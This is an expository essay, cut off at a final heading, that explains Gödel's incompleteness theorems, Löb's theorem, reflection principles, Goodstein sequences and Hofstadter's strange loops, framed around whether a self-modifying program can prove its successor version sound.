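# Gödel, Hofstadter and the logic of self-reference in reasoning about self-modifying AI

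## Formal systems, self-reference and Gödel's two theorems

A self-modifying program can change its own code, or even replace itself with a new version. Suppose such a program installs a new version only after proving, from axioms it already uses, that the new version will reason and act well. Two theorems limit what the program could prove. The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved both in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica And Related Systems* (1931). By the first, any consistent system of axioms with enough arithmetic in it can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements. By the second, no such system can prove its own consistency.

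The second theorem limits what the program can prove about a new version of itself. If both versions reason from the same axioms, a proof that the new one will never derive a contradiction also proves that the old one never will. Gödel's theorem rules out any such proof from those axioms. Consistency is a very modest requirement for a successor, so it matters exactly how the theorem works and what it still allows the program to prove.

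### Formal systems, truth and proof

A formal system has a fixed language, a set of axioms written in that language, and rules of inference that derive new formulas from old ones. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A theorem is the last line of a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that an algorithm must be able to decide whether a formula is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly. A machine can therefore check any proposed proof without understanding what the formulas mean. Finding a proof is harder. A machine can search by listing every proof in turn, but the search never ends if the statement has no proof.

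The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has the symbol 0, a stroke ′ that means "the next number", the signs +, × and =, and the usual variables and logical symbols. In this notation 1 is 0′ and 2 is 0′′. A few axioms fix how the symbols behave, among them x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′. Those two are enough to prove that 1 + 1 = 2. Putting 0′ for x and 0 for y in the second gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′. The first gives 0′ + 0 = 0′, so 0′ + 0′ = 0′′.

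PA also contains the principle of induction: if 0 has some property, and the property always passes from a number to the next one, then every number has it. PA includes one such axiom for each property its language can express, so it has infinitely many axioms, though checking whether a given statement is one of them is routine. Logicians write PA ⊢ φ for "PA proves φ".

A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence φ and its negation ¬φ. An inconsistent system is useless because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every sentence. A system is sound if all its theorems are true of the natural numbers. A sound system must be consistent, since φ and ¬φ cannot both be true, but a consistent system can still prove false sentences.

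Truth and provability are different. Whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes depends only on the numbers, but whether PA proves it depends on whether a certain finite list of formulas exists. One could still hope that PA proves every true sentence of its language and refutes every false one. A system is called complete if it proves or refutes every sentence. David Hilbert, the mathematician who had made formal proof itself an object of study, assumed in 1928 that PA was complete. This was a reasonable guess at the time. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that arithmetic with addition but without multiplication is complete, and Alfred Tarski later showed the same for the arithmetic of the real numbers, including multiplication.

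### Coding formulas as numbers

PA's language describes numbers and has no vocabulary for formulas or proofs. Gödel gave every formula a number, so that PA could express statements about what PA proves as statements about numbers. R. B. Braithwaite, in an introduction to the English translation of Gödel's paper, compared the method to Descartes's coordinates, which let a geometer prove things about points by doing algebra.

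The details of the coding are arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* works through a small version, which begins with a number for each symbol: 1 for 0, 2 for the stroke, 5 for =, 9 for ¬, and so on. The formula 0 = 0 then becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. To pack a sequence into a single number, use its members as exponents of the successive primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on:

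2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2 × 243 × 5 = 2430.

So 2430 is the Gödel number of 0 = 0. Every number has only one prime factorisation, so an expression can be recovered from its Gödel number. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2 and the expression 0′. The false formula 0 = 0′ (zero equals one) has the sequence 1, 5, 1, 2 and the Gödel number 2430 × 7² = 119,070. A proof is a sequence of formulas, and the same method encodes it as a single, enormous number.

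Facts about symbols now correspond to facts about numbers. In this coding, an expression begins with ¬ exactly when its number is divisible by 2⁹ = 512 but not by 1024. The claim that one line follows from two others by a given rule corresponds to a relation among three numbers, which is more complicated than divisibility but of the same general kind.

However, PA has symbols for addition and multiplication but none for powers, so Gödel recovered sequences from the remainders of a single number. For example, dividing 1522 by 7, 13 and 19 leaves remainders 3, 1 and 2. The divisors are 1 + 6, 1 + 2·6 and 1 + 3·6, so the pair (1522, 6) encodes the sequence 3, 1, 2. Gödel proved that a suitable pair exists for every finite sequence. Since addition and multiplication suffice to define remainders, PA can handle sequences of any length, and with them every step-by-step calculation.

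One can then write an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) that is true exactly when x is the number of a PA proof of the formula with number y. Checking a proof is mechanical, so for any two given numbers PA proves either that this relation holds between them or that it does not. The provability formula is ∃x Prf(x, y). For a sentence φ, □φ states that some number x is the number of a PA proof of φ.

□φ behaves differently from Prf. If PA proves φ, then PA also proves □φ, since it can verify the number of that proof. But if PA does not prove φ, there is no general reason for PA to prove ¬□φ. It would have to rule out infinitely many candidate proofs, and checking them one at a time would never finish.

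### The diagonal lemma, and the same trick in a program

Gödel's argument needs a sentence about its own Gödel number. The sentence includes instructions for calculating that number because it can't contain the numeral itself. A numeral in PA is a 0 followed by a row of strokes, and a formula's Gödel number is far larger than the number of symbols in the formula, so a sentence containing the numeral for its own Gödel number would have to be longer than itself.

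The construction uses substitution. Let sub(m, n) be the Gödel number of the formula that results when the numeral for n replaces the variable x in formula number m. This is a mechanical operation on numbers, so PA can express it. Let A(x) be any property of numbers that PA can express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* gives the construction as follows.

1. Form the formula B(x): "the number sub(x, x) has property A".
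2. B(x) is a formula like any other and has a Gödel number. Call it k.
3. Replace x in B(x) by the numeral for k, and call the resulting sentence D.

D states that sub(k, k) has property A. And what is sub(k, k)? It is the number of the sentence that results when k replaces x in formula number k. Formula number k is B(x), so the resulting sentence is B(k), which is D. PA can do this calculation too, and so, writing ⌜D⌝ for the Gödel number of D,

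PA ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

This is the diagonal lemma. For every property A that PA can express, there is a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to the claim that D has property A. People often read D as "I have property A". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against relying on that reading, because the lemma guarantees only that D and the claim are true or false together, and they need not mean the same thing. The proofs below use only the equivalence.

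Programmers know the same construction as a quine, a program that prints its own source code. (Douglas Hofstadter coined the name, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.) In the language Python, two lines are enough:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap in it, marked %r. The second line inserts the template into its own gap and prints the result, which is the full text of both lines. The template corresponds to B(x), and filling it with itself corresponds to sub(k, k). The program could also do other things with the result. If a programmer writes print(len(s % s)) in the second line and makes the matching change in the template, the program prints 50, the number of characters in its own source. It could run any other computation on its source, including a search for proofs about itself. So a self-modifying program can hold a complete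 description of itself and reason about it without paradox, and the limits that Gödel found do not rule this out.

One of them concerns truth. PA cannot express truth for its own language, a result usually named after Tarski. If PA could express the property of being the Gödel number of a true sentence, the diagonal lemma, applied to the negation of that property, would give a sentence L that is true exactly when it is not true, which is the liar paradox. PA can express provability, as □ shows, so provability and truth are different properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, Gödel first arrived at incompleteness by roughly this route. This argument does not exhibit a particular unprovable truth, and it depends on the notion of truth, which several philosophers in Gödel's Vienna regarded as suspect. The published proof avoids both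 drawbacks.

### The first incompleteness theorem

Apply the diagonal lemma to the property "is not provable in PA". The result is a sentence G, the Gödel sentence of PA, for which

PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G.

Suppose PA proves G. Then PA can verify the proof, so it proves □G. But by the equivalence, PA also proves ¬□G, a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. This half of the theorem assumes only that PA is consistent.

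Now suppose that PA proves ¬G. By the equivalence it also proves □G, which says that some number is the number of a proof of G. But if PA is consistent, it has no proof of G, because it proves ¬G. PA can correctly check each number, so it proves that 0 is not the number of a proof of G, that 1 is not, and so on. It would then prove that a number of a certain kind exists while refuting every candidate. PA could still be consistent, because a proof is finite and cannot use infinitely many refutations. Gödel therefore assumed ω-consistency, a stronger property that rules out this combination by definition. A weaker assumption, 1-consistency, is enough. It says that PA proves no false sentence of the form "there is a number such that...", where a finite calculation can check each candidate. Every sound system is 1-consistent.

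J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936 by changing the sentence. A sentence φ is Rosser-provable if it has a proof and no proof of ¬φ has a smaller Gödel number. In a consistent system, the Rosser-provable sentences are exactly the provable ones. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence R that PA proves equivalent to "R is not Rosser-provable", which means "for every proof of R there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller number".

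Suppose that PA is consistent. If PA proves R, let n be the number of the proof. Then no number below n is the number of a proof of ¬R, and PA can prove this case by case because there are only finitely many such numbers. So PA proves that R is Rosser-provable, and hence proves ¬R, which contradicts its consistency. If PA instead proves ¬R, let m be the number of that proof. Then no number up to m is the number of a proof of R, and PA can prove this in the same way. Any proof of R would therefore have a number above m, with the proof of ¬R below it. So PA proves that R is not Rosser-provable, and hence proves R, which is also a contradiction. Rosser's comparison of proof numbers replaces Gödel's infinite check with a finite one, so consistency is enough to show that PA proves neither R nor ¬R.

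If PA is consistent, G is true, because G is equivalent to the statement that no number is the number of a proof of G, and the first half of the argument showed that none is. This is the source of the phrase "true but unprovable", where "unprovable" means unprovable in PA. Adding G to PA as an axiom gives a system that proves G in one line. But the new system has a different provability formula, and so has its own Gödel sentence, which it cannot settle. The same happens however many axioms one adds, even infinitely many, so long as a machine can still recognise them.

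Gödel's proof also applies to systems other than PA. He worked in a larger system, adapted from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and remarked that the proof requires only that mechanical rules define the system's axioms and inferences, and that the system can express every relation that a certain kind of step-by-step calculation decides. The usual axioms of set theory, on which mathematicians can base nearly all their work, meet both conditions. Almost any set of axioms rich enough for a program to reason about programs would meet them too.

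### The second incompleteness theorem

Gödel took a doctorate in Vienna in 1929. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* describes his dissertation as a proof of the completeness of first-order logic. Completeness here means that the rules of logic derive everything that follows from given axioms, which is a different sense from the one in the incompleteness theorems. He announced the first incompleteness theorem almost in passing, in a discussion at a conference in Königsberg on 7 September 1930. John von Neumann, who was in the audience, saw at once that it was important. On 20 November he wrote to Gödel with a "remarkable" corollary, the unprovability of consistency. Gödel had already found it and sent off the paper that contained it.

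The corollary comes from the first half of the proof above, which shows that if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove G. That argument uses only elementary reasoning about finite lists of symbols. Gödel numbers let us formalize such reasoning in PA, so we can carry out the argument within PA.

To state this exactly, write ⊥ for the false formula 0 = 0′. An inconsistent system proves every formula and a consistent one does not prove ⊥, so the sentence ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA. In the small coding above, it states that no number is the number of a proof of formula 119,070. The derivation then relies on three facts about □, which Martin Löb put into their now standard form in 1955:

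- If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
- PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ. (PA proves the first fact about itself.)
- PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). (Provability respects the basic rule of inference.)

From these the theorem takes a few lines.

1. PA ⊢ G → ¬□G, by the construction of G.
2. PA ⊢ □G → □¬□G, by the first and third facts applied to line 1.
3. PA ⊢ □G → □□G, by the second fact.
4. PA ⊢ □G → □⊥. By lines 2 and 3, if G is provable then so are both □G and its negation, and from those two ⊥ follows.
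5. PA ⊢ ¬□⊥ → ¬□G, which is line 4 turned round.
6. PA ⊢ ¬□⊥ → G, by the construction of G again.

Line 6 is the first half of the first theorem, proved within PA. If PA also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove G, but by the first theorem a consistent PA does not prove G. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. PA also proves the converse of line 6, so G, which looks artificial, is equivalent within PA to something people care about, the consistency of PA.

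Gödel only sketched this proof and promised a fuller version in a sequel that never appeared. The first detailed proof appeared in a 1939 book by Hilbert and Paul Bernays, written mostly by Bernays, and it largely ended serious opposition among logicians.

One consequence of the theorem is that PA cannot prove that any particular sentence is unprovable in PA. If PA proved ¬□φ for even one φ, it would also prove its own consistency, because an inconsistent system proves everything. A program that reasons in PA can establish that a sentence has no proof below a given length by checking every proof below that length, but it can never establish in PA that the sentence has no proof of any length.

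### What the theorems leave open

The second theorem shows that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, but another system often can. The theorem therefore does not rule out ever knowing whether arithmetic is consistent. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA in 1936 using a form of induction that goes beyond the natural numbers, up to an infinite ordinal called ε₀. PA cannot prove that this form of induction is valid. Set theory also proves the consistency of PA. Gödel himself wrote that his result did not contradict Hilbert's standpoint, since there might be elementary consistency proofs that the system in question cannot express.

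Whether a self-modifying program can prove its successor consistent therefore depends on how its own axioms relate to the successor's. A program that reasons in set theory can prove that a successor reasoning in PA will never contradict itself, but a program that reasons in PA cannot prove this about a successor that also reasons in PA.

By itself, a system's proof of its own consistency would be weak evidence, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that one. Someone who doubted PA would therefore gain little from a proof in PA that PA is consistent. The lack of such a proof matters more for a program that accepts its axioms and tries to extend the same confidence to a copy of itself, because the theorem blocks that step even when the confidence is well founded.

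Whether a system can prove its own consistency also depends on how the consistency statement is written. If "provable" means Rosser-provable, then PA does prove that ⊥ is not provable. PA has a proof of ¬⊥ with some code number m, it can check that no number up to m codes a proof of ⊥, and any later proof of ⊥ would fail Rosser's test because the proof of ¬⊥ came first. This result gives no evidence that PA is consistent, because the definition excludes any proof of a statement that has an earlier refutation, so the theorem would hold even if PA were inconsistent. A designer who wanted a program to certify itself could always find a provable formula that looks like a consistency statement, but would learn nothing from it about whether the program will ever derive a contradiction.

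J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows no machine can equal a human mind, because any consistent machine has a Gödel sentence G that it cannot prove but that people can see is true. Roger Penrose later made similar arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a wide consensus that these arguments fail, and the usual objection seems decisive. People can see only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that too (line 6 above). To conclude that G is true, a person would also need to know that the system is consistent, and people have no general ability to tell. Even a system's designer may be unable to tell. Alonzo Church suggested in 1932 that a system of his own might escape Gödel's theorem, and two of his students later proved that it was inconsistent.

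Finally, a consistent system can still prove false statements. If PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥, so adding □⊥ as an axiom produces no contradiction. The resulting consistent system proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that the system itself is inconsistent, since it contains PA. Gödel noted in 1931 that such systems exist. They are possible because the axioms of PA fit other structures besides the ordinary numbers, including some with extra "infinite" elements after all the ordinary ones. In some of those structures, one of the extra elements satisfies the formula for being a proof of ⊥, although no ordinary number does.

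A successor that reasoned in this system would never contradict itself. But it would prove that a computer searching for a contradiction in PA will eventually find one and stop, and if it acted on that theorem, it might wait forever. A program that vets its successors would therefore need to know that at least the theorems they act on are true, which a consistency proof does not establish. Löb's theorem shows exactly how much of its own soundness a system can prove.

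## Löb's theorem and why a system cannot vouch for its own proofs

Gödel's sentence G is equivalent in PA to the statement that PA does not prove G. In 1952 the American logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case. The diagonal lemma also gives a sentence H for which

PA ⊢ H ↔ □H,

so H amounts to "I am provable". Does PA prove H?

Gödel's argument does not settle whether PA proves H. A proof of G would lead to a contradiction, but either answer about H seems consistent. If PA proves H, then H is true. If PA does not prove H, then H is false, and we would expect a false sentence to have no proof. The only possibility we can rule out immediately is that PA proves ¬H, because that would also give a proof of ¬□H, and a consistent PA cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable. Halbach and Visser (2014), in *The Henkin Sentence*, think Henkin had probably noticed this, since he asked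 only whether the sentence was provable or independent.

Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula expresses "provable". He accepted any formula that PA proves of exactly the Gödel numbers of theorems. This condition allows contrived formulas, and Henkin himself supplied a simple example. Let K be the sentence "K is identical to K, or K is provable", and let the new formula for provability be "x is identical to K, or x is provable". K is trivially a theorem, so the new formula still picks out exactly the theorems. K also states that K satisfies this formula, so here the answer to Henkin's question is yes. Replacing "is identical to" with "is not identical to" and "or" with "and" in both K and the formula gives a sentence that PA refutes. In a review of Kreisel's paper, Henkin objected that these contrived formulas express something other than provability, and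 that the question about the standard formula □ was still open.

Martin Löb settled the question in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955) by showing that PA proves Henkin's sentence, H. His first version dealt only with that sentence. Henkin, who later confirmed to Visser that he was the journal's anonymous referee, pointed out that the method proved a much more general result, and Löb published that.

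**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

Henkin's sentence is a special case, because PA ⊢ □H → H by the construction of H. The theorem also holds for any system that contains PA and has axioms a machine can recognise, where □ means provability in that system.

### The proof

The proof of Löb's theorem has the same structure as a joke argument that Santa Claus exists. Let S be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose that S is true. Then if S is true, Santa Claus exists, and since we supposed that S is true, Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists. That is S itself, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

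Löb's paper includes this paradox, again at the referee's suggestion, with an arbitrary sentence in place of the one about Santa Claus. Unlike the liar paradox, it does not use the word "not". Philosophers call it Curry's paradox, after the logician Haskell Curry, who published a version in 1942.

PA is safe from the paradox because it cannot express truth for its own language. It can express provability, so the argument can start again with "provable" in place of "true". The proof needs only the three facts about □ used to prove the second incompleteness theorem: (a) if PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ; (b) PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ); and (c) PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

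Let φ be any sentence for which PA ⊢ □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L, "if L is provable, then φ", for which PA ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ).

1. PA ⊢ L → (□L → φ), by the construction of L.
2. PA ⊢ □(L → (□L → φ)), by (a) applied to line 1.
3. PA ⊢ □L → □(□L → φ), by (b).
4. PA ⊢ □L → (□□L → □φ), by (b) again.
5. PA ⊢ □L → □□L, by (c).
6. PA ⊢ □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. PA ⊢ □L → φ, from line 6 and the assumption that PA ⊢ □φ → φ.
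8. PA ⊢ L, from line 7, by the construction of L.
9. PA ⊢ □L, by (a) applied to line 8.
10. PA ⊢ φ, from lines 7 and 9.

Lines 1 to 6 hold for every φ, including false ones. They correspond to the first half of the joke, except that they end at "φ is provable" instead of φ. PA cannot in general get from "φ is provable" to φ. The assumption supplies that step at line 7, and the rest of the joke then works as a valid proof.

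Line 9 is easy to misuse because (a) applies only to theorems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who later worked on self-modifying agents, built a puzzle on this point in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*. Suppose we compress Löb's theorem into the single formula (□φ → φ) → φ and treat it as a theorem for every φ. If φ has no proof, then □φ is false, so □φ → φ is true, and φ follows. Every unprovable sentence would then be true, including 2 = 1.

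The mistake is to treat □φ → φ as a temporary assumption and still use line 9. Line 8 then shows only that L follows from that assumption. PA has not proved L, so (a) cannot be used to derive □L. The correct formula is □(□φ → φ) → □φ, which PA proves and which is Löb's theorem stated within PA.

### The second incompleteness theorem again

Let φ be the contradiction ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is another way to write ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. Löb's theorem then gives Gödel's second theorem in one step: if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves ⊥.

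Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem, as Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) note in *Feferman's completeness theorem*. Suppose PA ⊢ □φ → φ. Then PA + ¬φ, the system obtained by adding ¬φ to PA as an axiom, proves ¬□φ, which states that PA does not prove φ. PA can also prove that if it does not prove φ, then PA + ¬φ is consistent. PA + ¬φ therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it must be inconsistent, so PA proves φ.

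So the two theorems rest on the same limitation. Löb's theorem is more useful for a program that relies on proofs, because it covers every sentence the program might try to prove, not only the statement that its proof system is consistent.

### The soundness schema

The soundness schema of PA consists of the sentence □φ → φ for each sentence φ. Löb's theorem shows that PA can prove □φ → φ exactly when φ is already a theorem of PA.

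This is surprising because every sentence in the schema is true if PA is sound. If φ has a proof, φ is true, and if it has none, the sentence holds trivially because its "if" part is false. Anyone who reads a proof in PA and concludes something about numbers relies on the same idea. Most logics of knowledge even have a corresponding axiom, that if someone knows φ, then φ is true. Gödel had already remarked in 1933 that this axiom fails for provability in a fixed system, since its instance for ⊥ would let the system prove its own consistency.

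PA also comes very close to proving the schema. For every particular number n and every sentence φ,

PA ⊢ Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝) → φ.

For any specific number n, PA proves that if n encodes a proof of φ, then φ. If n does encode a proof of φ, then PA proves φ, and the implication follows. If it doesn't, PA can verify that, and the implication holds because its first part is false. A program that reasons in PA can therefore infer φ from any specific proof of φ that it has. It can also cover all proofs up to a fixed length in one theorem, since there are only finitely many. But the sentence □φ → φ covers proofs of every length, and PA cannot prove it unless it also proves φ.

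Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a program that reasons in PA has found neither a proof nor a refutation of it, and is about to hand the search to a second program with the same axioms. The first program tries to prove beforehand that if the second finds a proof, the conjecture is true. This guarantee does not imply that the conjecture is true, or that anyone will ever find a proof. Yet by Löb's theorem, PA proves the guarantee only if PA proves the conjecture. The first program therefore can't prove the guarantee in advance unless the search was bound to succeed. In that case, the proof above would turn the guarantee itself into a proof of the conjecture.

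Even when PA refutes a sentence, it cannot prove that the sentence is true if PA proves it. For example, PA proves that 1 + 1 is not 3, but it cannot prove "if PA proves that 1 + 1 = 3, then 1 + 1 = 3". Together with the refutation, this would show that 1 + 1 = 3 has no proof in PA, and hence that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. An agent needs guarantees of this kind to rely on conclusions its successor has not yet reached.

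Whether a designer can add the missing sentences as axioms depends on which system's proofs they are about. A set of axioms can refer to itself, by the same technique that lets a program print its own source code. So the designer could define a system S whose axioms are those of PA together with "if S proves φ, then φ" for every φ. But S contains PA, so Löb's theorem applies to it: if S proves "if S proves φ, then φ", then S proves φ. Since S has that sentence as an axiom for every φ, it proves every φ, including ⊥. This is what Yudkowsky meant when he wrote that a mathematical system "cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent".

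The safe alternative is to add PA's soundness schema to PA without adding one for the enlarged system.

### Adding the schema as an axiom

For any system T, let T+1 be T plus the soundness schema for T. In the new axioms, □ still means "provable in T". Löb's theorem for T+1 concerns provability in T+1, which is a different formula, so the argument against S does not apply. If T is sound, the new axioms are true, and T+1 is sound too.

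T+1 proves that T is consistent, because the schema for T includes the instance for ⊥. T+1 does not prove its own consistency, but adding the schema for T+1 gives T+2, which does prove it, and so on. Someone who accepts T seems to have every reason to accept T+1. Welch makes this point in *Truth and Turing* by asking who would work in PA if they believed that it was inconsistent.

One detail of the definition makes a large difference. So far the schema has covered one sentence at a time. A stronger version also covers formulas φ(x) with a variable:

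for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n).

Logicians call the weaker version local reflection and the stronger one uniform reflection. The difference matters when T proves each of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on separately. Concluding "φ(n) for every n" from local reflection would require infinitely many sentences of the schema, but a proof can use only finitely many. With uniform reflection, a single sentence is enough. From here on, T+1 means T plus uniform reflection.

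### Goodstein sequences

A theorem that Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 shows how much PA gains from this step. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents, and their exponents, written the same way. For example, 35 is 2⁵ + 2 + 1, and since 5 is 2² + 1, the full form is 2^(2² + 1) + 2 + 1. Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next number. That number is written the same way with powers of 3, and changing every 3 to a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the one after it. The sequence continues like this until it reaches 0.

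The sequence starting from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence starting from 4 is much longer. Since 4 is 2², the next number is 3³ − 1 = 26, followed by 41, 60, 83 and 109. The numbers keep growing for a very long time, but Goodstein's theorem states that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. The one from 4 does so after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits.

The proof uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal is ω. After it come ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω·2, later ω², and later still ω^ω. However high one starts, one can only step down through the ordinals finitely many times. Now replace the current base in each term of the sequence by ω. For the sequence from 4 this gives:

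| Number | Written in its base | With ω for the base |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The numbers in the first column rise, while the ordinals in the last column fall. Changing the base does not change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 always lowers it. Since the ordinals cannot decrease forever, the sequence must end.

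All of these ordinals lie below ε₀, the first ordinal above the whole series ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. PA can code them as numbers. For each member of the series, PA can prove that a computable descent from it must end, but each higher member needs a longer proof that uses induction on a more complicated property. PA has no single proof that covers the whole series. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem by any other route either.

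Write E(m) for "the sequence that starts from m reaches 0". The position is then as follows.

1. For each particular m, PA proves E(m). In principle PA could do this by calculating the sequence to its end, but the proof by ordinals is far shorter.
2. The proofs by ordinals follow a recipe, and PA can verify that the recipe works for every m. So PA proves "for every m, PA proves E(m)".
3. PA+1 has the axiom "for every m, if PA proves E(m), then E(m)".
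4. So PA+1 proves "for every m, E(m)", which is Goodstein's theorem.

This theorem is about ordinary numbers and doesn't mention formulas or proofs. The only reason PA cannot prove it is that PA lacks an axiom about its own soundness. The connection is exact for a wider family of sequences, in which the base may grow by any rule of a simple computable kind. According to *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024), the statement that all of those sequences end is equivalent, over PA, to the 1-consistency of PA.

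Goodstein came close to finding this. The original title of his paper was "A note on Gentzen's theorem", a reference to Gentzen's consistency proof by induction up to ε₀. Rathjen's *Goodstein revisited* (2014) describes how he changed the title and removed a passage about unprovability after comments on the draft. In Rathjen's view, Goodstein could easily have obtained a natural theorem that PA cannot prove, decades before logicians had one.

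### Turing, Feferman and the missing top

The sequence can continue past the finite numbers. Let T+ω be the system that combines the axioms of T, T+1, T+2 and so on. It also has its own provability formula, so it has a soundness schema that it cannot prove. Adding that schema gives T+ω+1, and the construction continues through the ordinals.

Alan Turing studied such sequences in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939 as *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. Gödel's theorem shows that every system is incomplete, but also how to make a more complete one, and Turing wanted to know how much he could prove by repeating that step. His result at first looks very strong. It concerns sentences of the form "every number has property P", where a finite calculation can check P for each number. Goldbach's conjecture has this form. Turing proved that for any true sentence of this kind, some version of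 T+ω+1 proves it, even if each step adds only a statement of consistency.

The catch is that T+ω has many versions. A machine must be able to recognise the axioms of T+ω, so the definition needs a program that lists the systems T, T+1, T+2 and so on. Many programs produce the same list, and Turing chose one that also tests P. For each n, the program checks whether P holds for every number up to n. If so, it lists T+n as usual. If it ever finds a counterexample, it lists the system one step above the whole sequence.

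Suppose there were a counterexample. The combined system would then contain a system that proves the combined system consistent, so the combined system would prove its own consistency and, by Gödel's second theorem, be inconsistent. This argument is elementary enough for T+ω+1 to carry out, and T+ω+1 has an axiom stating that the combined system is consistent. So T+ω+1 proves that there is no counterexample.

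This doesn't help anyone discover whether a conjecture is true. The program lists the intended systems only if the conjecture is true, so nobody can know that the result is the real T+ω+1 without already knowing that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* adds that the infinitely many consistency axioms play no role in the proof, and that a similarly doctored definition of T itself would have the same effect.

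Turing hoped to reach more complicated sentences too, such as those of the form "for every x there is a y". In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman showed that local reflection cannot reach all of them. If T already proves φ, then □φ → φ adds nothing. Otherwise it follows from the true sentence ¬□φ, which means that no number is the number of a proof of φ. So however often one adds local reflection to PA, the result never proves more than PA plus all the true sentences of the "every number has property P" kind, which is not enough to prove Goodstein's theorem.

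Feferman proved that, with uniform reflection, every true sentence of arithmetic is a theorem of some system in the progression. Pakhomov and colleagues have since worked out how many steps this takes. A suitable ordering of length ω + 1 is enough for a true sentence that begins "for every x there is a y such that for every z" and continues with something a finite calculation can check. Each further pair of alternations between "for every" and "there is" raises the exponent of ω by one.

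Like Turing's proof, Feferman's builds the truth of the sentence into the definition of the axioms, so it doesn't help us find out what is true. Torkel Franzén pointed out in a 2003 message to a logicians' mailing list that, with a different choice of definitions, one can repeat uniform reflection through all the ordinals that a program can describe and still miss some true sentences of the simplest kind, "every number has property P". Other choices capture every truth of arithmetic along a single path, but according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths of arithmetic.

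No system that a program could use is the strongest. If a machine can recognise the axioms of T+α, it can also recognise those of T+α+1, which proves the soundness schema that T+α lacks. By Feferman's theorem, combining all the sound systems of every such progression over PA would give a system that contains every truth of arithmetic. By Gödel's first theorem, no machine could recognise the axioms of that system, so a program could not even check whether a proof in it was correct.

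## Hofstadter on self-reference and the level that does not change

Many people who later worked on AI, including Yudkowsky, learned of these results from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The book is about how a mind can arise from parts that have no mind, and it draws on logic, Bach's canons, Escher's prints, genetics and computer programs. Hofstadter also takes up a question raised by the endless sequence of stronger systems, which is whether a program that rewrites its own rules can ever get outside them. He thinks it cannot, because however much of itself a program can change, something it does not change has to carry out the changes.

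### Strange loops

A strange loop, in Hofstadter's sense, occurs when moving up or down through the levels of a hierarchy unexpectedly leads back to the starting level. A tangled hierarchy is a system that contains a strange loop. One canon in Bach's *Musical Offering* starts in C minor and ends a whole tone higher, in D minor, where the players can begin it again. After six rounds they are back in C minor, an octave higher. Escher's lithograph *Drawing Hands* shows a right hand and a left hand drawing each other. An artist is normally a level above the drawing, but here each hand is a level above the other.

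The book's main example is Gödel's sentence G. Bertrand Russell had shown that letting sets contain themselves without restriction leads to contradictions, so in *Principia Mathematica* he and Whitehead sorted objects into levels and let a set contain only objects from the level below. Self-reference still arises through arithmetic, though the levels seemed to rule it out. G is a formula about numbers, which should put it one level below statements about which formulas have proofs, but it is also one of those statements. Nobody designed *Principia* or PA to allow this, but it comes with being able to express enough arithmetic.

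### Can a program step outside itself?

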